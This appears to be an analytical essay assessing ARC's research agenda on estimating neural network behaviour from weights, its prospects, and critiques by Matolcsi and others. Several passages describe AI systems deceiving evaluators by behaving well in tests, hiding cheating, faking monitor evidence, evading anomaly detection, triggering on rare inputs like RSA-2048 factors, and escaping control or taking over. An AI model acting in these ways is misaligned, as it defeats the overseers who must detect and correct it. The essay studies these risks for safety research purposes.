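ARC has achieved much less here. Its main test bed is AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC is trying to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights.

ARC fully succeeded on the network with 10 parameters. That network errs about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can predict this rate with a short calculation, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. On the network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It failed on the network with 432 parameters. Researchers identified what several of the units compute, such as the largest number seen so far, but couldn't use this to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy as efficiently as sampling could. ARC says that matching sampling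 on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

The successes also came from people studying each network by hand, but ARC's plan requires an algorithm that does this automatically. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress towards such an algorithm for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, though it had not solved the problem.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network eight units wide to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates get worse as training moves the weights away from random values, which is the most important difficulty for the larger plan.

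### The plan as of June 2026

In his post, written in his own name and not ARC's, Winer described how the pieces should eventually fit together. An algorithm tracks a model's training and records each new piece of structure as it forms. It turns these records into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which calculates the probability that the model will do something catastrophic on realistic inputs. Training then pushes that probability down. The model could learn this way to avoid a catastrophe that had never occurred, even in testing.

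Winer lists five ingredients, of which the estimators are the most advanced because of the results on random networks. He thinks the work is easy to divide up, so one academic could work on transformers and another on a problem from physics.

ARC has made much less progress on detecting structure and turning it into advice. Winer's best guess is that the advice should be a form of compression. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for instance, learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle describe it completely. But he admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that finding explanations might be extremely hard.

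ARC can't simply wait and analyse the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights could be scrambled in the same way, only someone who had tracked them during training could know how the model worked.

The estimators must also work on real data. So far they mostly assume that inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as the normal, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the inputs to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem, but Winer believes it has recently become a set of well-defined technical questions.

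Someone also has to specify good behaviour precisely enough to train on. Winer would like an AI that defers to the user's later judgement on hard questions, without manipulating that judgement. He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect to be able to test any solution for years.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea that led ARC to heuristic arguments, is now the optional fifth ingredient. It would still be valuable, because a clever model might fool the system that decides which outputs are catastrophic, making the estimated risk too low. Some of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic about it, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to understand why trained models perform well.

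## How likely is the research to make powerful AI safer?

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he estimated in *Returning to ARC* that it had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also estimated that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In 2025, David Matolcsi, who had worked on the same agenda for 15 months, put its chance of success at roughly zero.

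### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that penalising a model for cheating during training may teach it either to stop or to cheat where nobody will notice. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely. A powerful model that learned to hide its cheating might escape human control just to avoid penalties, and it would then have a reason to keep people from finding out. A model with its own long-term goals would be worse, because it would behave well in every test so that people would deploy it widely, and training would reward this behaviour.

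He sorts most alignment research into three kinds: adjusting training so that models turn out better, monitoring and restricting models so that a takeover would fail, and detecting misalignment. He supports all three but thinks similar methods could fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, adjusting it won't help. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detecting misalignment doesn't correct it.

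Christiano therefore sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He told a reader that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

The world would then need a new method quickly. Christiano expects efforts to slow AI down to delay it by months or years, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. He expects that time to be chaotic, with most people focused on immediate threats, so he wants someone to do the thinking now. He believes it can be done in advance because AI has developed much as he described in 2016. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have outlined much the same world a decade ago, except for the timing.

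Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. It depends on two bets, the first being that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, this may be surprising, but in nearly every such case people have eventually worked out why. Language models are an exception so far. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but he can't derive the rate from its weights. He thinks such models differ from other computations only in being more complicated, and that this first bet is very likely correct.

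The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training uses gradient descent, a long series of small automatic adjustments, to find far more complex patterns, so perhaps gradient descent can find the explanations too. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The history of mathematics is encouraging but may be a biased sample, because patterns that nobody could explain are less likely to have become famous.

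### What the estimate depends on

A cut from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. The estimate is roughly the product of three factors: the chance that ARC succeeds, the share of the risk that success would remove, and how much of the chance of success depends on ARC working now. Christiano gives a number only for the first, which he puts at 10%. He says success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's current work "significantly" raises the odds. The other two factors must therefore multiply to about 20%, or a little less, because he also counts some smaller benefits.

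Only the 10% and the resulting 0.4 points in the first row below are Christiano's. The other inputs are invented to show how much each factor matters.

| Chance of success | Share of risk removed | Share of that chance due to ARC's current work | Cut in a 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.08 points |

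The share of risk removed may be lower than Christiano's phrase suggests. He said it was fairly likely that AI would take over because developers didn't apply existing methods well enough, even though those methods could work in principle. A new method would help less in that case, since the same developers might not apply it well either.

ARC's chance of success depends on how much time is left. In November, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. If ARC can't succeed within a year, it needs a 15% chance of success in the other two thirds of cases to have a 10% chance overall.

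The estimate also leaves out any harm the research might do. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that compact explanations of how AI systems think could help developers build more efficient systems.

Christiano leads the organisation he is assessing, and he called his own view biased when he compared ARC with other attempts to understand networks from the inside. Still, 10% is a modest estimate for an organisation's leader to give. According to Matolcsi, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance in 2023 and 2024, so Christiano's estimate is at the bottom of the old range despite the progress since. But the staff's range may have been too high, because people who thought the chance was near zero would mostly not have joined ARC, or would have left, as Matolcsi did.

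Christiano made one prediction that donors can check fairly soon. He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He also told a reader that explaining the tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training does. Outsiders could verify success on AlgZoo, but would probably have to rely on ARC to admit failure. The reader claimed in reply to have already calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights, but the code is private and the posted summary doesn't show that the calculation takes less compute than sampling.

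### Matolcsi's doubts about explanations

ARC has few detailed outside critics. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists nothing under "critiques" and includes Matolcsi's posts among the outputs of ARC's agenda. Matolcsi is a mathematician who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He then joined the European AI Office, though he writes in a personal capacity. ARC supported his three posts and recommended them in its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

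Mowshowitz explained his estimate of roughly zero by saying that, given the stakes, he would have concluded he should work at ARC if the number were any higher. The estimate is therefore better read as an overall judgment than as a careful probability. He did think the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique along the way.

In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi wrote that he spent most of his time at ARC asking Christiano and Mark Xu how the plan could work, and could never reproduce their answers afterwards. He joked that ARC should have replaced him with a rock with "Isn't this clearly impossible?" written on it. A colleague replied that his objections concerned finer details, and that nobody could tell whether they were fatal without examining those details. Still, if a mathematician couldn't reconstruct the answers after more than a year, ARC probably hadn't worked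 them out very clearly.

The main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* was that some facts have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" usually continues with "Obama". The reasons for this lie in American history, so ARC has to take the pattern as given. But if ARC takes too much as given, it might also accept "this model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, and a deceptive model would pass.

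Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort on irrelevant ones. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A search for deeper explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the deception.

Christiano answered these points after his return in 2026. ARC no longer accepts any unexplained facts about the computation. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC should be able to derive this mechanistically, and more accurately than by playing many games. ARC takes only facts about outside data as given, and prefers the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough, but "This model always behaves well" wouldn't qualify because it is about as complicated as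 the model itself.

He thinks the budget problem has mostly gone away too. ARC now wants a single explanation that covers everything the model has learned. The estimator handles the remaining unstructured detail by using more compute on each question, so nobody has to choose in advance which parts to explain.

These replies clarify the plan but don't make it easier to carry out. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious, and ARC still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters.

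The problem of real data also remains, because ARC must still decide which facts about the world to model. In 2025, one of Matolcsi's former colleagues conceded to him that no realistic application could avoid this problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. Christiano is optimistic about the prospects and wants to test them once ARC can explain networks on purely computational tasks.

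Two narrower objections still apply. An AI might hire people or build another AI to do a job, and an explanation that simply assumes these helpers are competent can't show whether they do it honestly. Christiano agreed and said ARC's method offers no guarantee about the systems that an aligned AI might build. A company might also reuse a base model it trained years ago, in which case ARC would have missed the training it wanted to follow. Matolcsi believed ARC saw this as potentially fatal. The plan Winer described in 2026 still relies on tracking the training.

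Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in substance. The critic most familiar with the old answers has therefore not assessed the new ones.

### Anomaly detection and rare outputs

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi returned to ARC's example of an AI that guards a diamond. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI builds its own swarm to defeat them. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the anomaly detector might raise an alarm. Matolcsi feared that false alarms would be constant, and that even a robber using a new type of drill could trigger one.

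ARC's proposed solution relied on faked evidence being fragile. If an AI fakes the picture from only one of two cameras, the pictures disagree, whereas if it only half protects the diamond, both may show an empty vault. ARC could therefore delete parts of the AI's plan and check whether the predicted pictures still agreed. Matolcsi replied that this might miss an AI that hired someone else to fake all the pictures. It could also wrongly flag an honest AI that was defending the cameras from a robber, and ARC had no answer to that case.

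He also argued that if a model behaves well only to gain power later, it is still acting for its usual reason when it tries to seize that power.

Tests by other researchers give some support to his pessimism. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that anomaly detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers could not test the explanations ARC hopes to build, because these don't exist yet.

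Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in June 2026 that Matolcsi's account was missing much of what ARC now considers central. Anomaly detection is optional in the new plan, so these objections no longer threaten the whole plan. But without anomaly detection, ARC must rely on a definition of catastrophe, which has a similar weakness.

Christiano suggested asking the estimator how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model attempts a takeover, unless the takeover is so thorough that investigators would find nothing. To get around this, he proposed asking about an imaginary investigation with every AI shut down, but he called this solution "far from bulletproof".

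Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, is about rare failures. Suppose a model turns dangerous only when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three would appear together in about 8 of every trillion prompts if the properties are independent, but in 1 of every 5,000 if they always occur together. It may be impossible to tell from the weights which is true, because the link is in how people write prompts. ARC answered that it only needs to know as much about such links as the model does, but Matolcsi never understood what that meant.

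He also complained that ARC's early method for language models did worse than importance sampling. The 2026 algorithm has since beaten the alternatives, but only on random networks.

A more accurate estimator would not solve Matolcsi's hardest case, which he took from Christiano. An AI could behave perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then attack. Realistic test inputs would almost never include those factors, so an accurate estimator would report a negligible risk until someone found them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves until it detects that the year is 2032, which is easier to handle because developers can put a future date in their test inputs. Matolcsi wrote that ARC acknowledged the RSA-2048 problem and hoped more sophisticated methods would solve it.

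### Will experiments on real models be enough?

Many alignment researchers would rather train real models, observe how they behave and adjust the training. This approach has had some success. Christiano's best-known contribution to alignment, learning from human feedback, came from experiments. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, although he remained very worried about future ones. ARC's methods don't yet work on current language models.

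Christiano accepts much of this objection. He thinks existing methods can work in principle in 70–80% of cases, and that in those cases the default choice for a technical person is to improve them. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

He replies that ARC's approach doesn't depend on the same assumption. Experimental methods work only if adjusting a model's training reliably affects how it behaves in new situations. But a deceptive model can behave like a good one on every training example, so the two would get the same score on behaviour alone, though they might get different scores based on how they work. He also doubts that researchers will learn much from watching current methods fail, since a model that hacks a company to earn reward may differ from one that overthrows a government only in how capable it is.

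A commenter argued that no alignment technique now in use has a chance of working on much stronger systems. If that is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano estimates.

This is a good argument for having a few people try something different, and ARC has only five researchers. I find no reason in it to move most of the field into theory, and Christiano doesn't ask for that.

### Will AI do this work anyway?

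AI systems now prove major theorems, and one has disproved an ARC conjecture. They may soon do this research much faster than ARC's staff can. If so, the staff's work today might save the AI systems only a few days.

Christiano expects AI to help a lot, but he thinks preparation is still worthwhile. In a crisis, AI systems might produce plausible but shallow work on strategy and new concepts, and people might not be able to check unfamiliar ideas quickly enough to trust them. He expects AI to be more useful for problems that someone has already made precise. ARC is trying to make problems precise, and to automate as much of its own research as possible.

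ARC's work is well suited to automation because researchers can often check an estimate by running the network many times, without trusting the AI that produced it. This check doesn't work for failures too rare to sample, where researchers would need a proof or some other reason to trust the estimate.

Automation probably raises ARC's chance of success but lowers the share of that chance that depends on work done now. If the chance rose from 10% to 20% and the share fell from 40% to 20%, the benefit of ARC's current work would stay the same.

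### Would policy do more?

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, argued in 2024 that donors would do better to fund AI policy than technical research. A successful policy could slow every developer at once, while a new alignment method helps only if it works in time and companies use it.

Christiano's recent warnings strengthen this argument. He told Patel that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If superintelligence could be a year away, a project that may need several years depends on somebody slowing AI development. According to Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control.

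But a delay reduces the risk only if people use it to solve the problem or agree not to build systems they can't control. Christiano wrote in August that attempts to delay dangerous AI for a meaningful length of time would quite possibly fail, and he expects even a successful delay to be short. He divides his time accordingly, spending one day a week at CAISI and most of the rest at ARC. For a donor who shares his view of the timing, the next dollar is better spent on policy unless ARC could use it to get results sooner.
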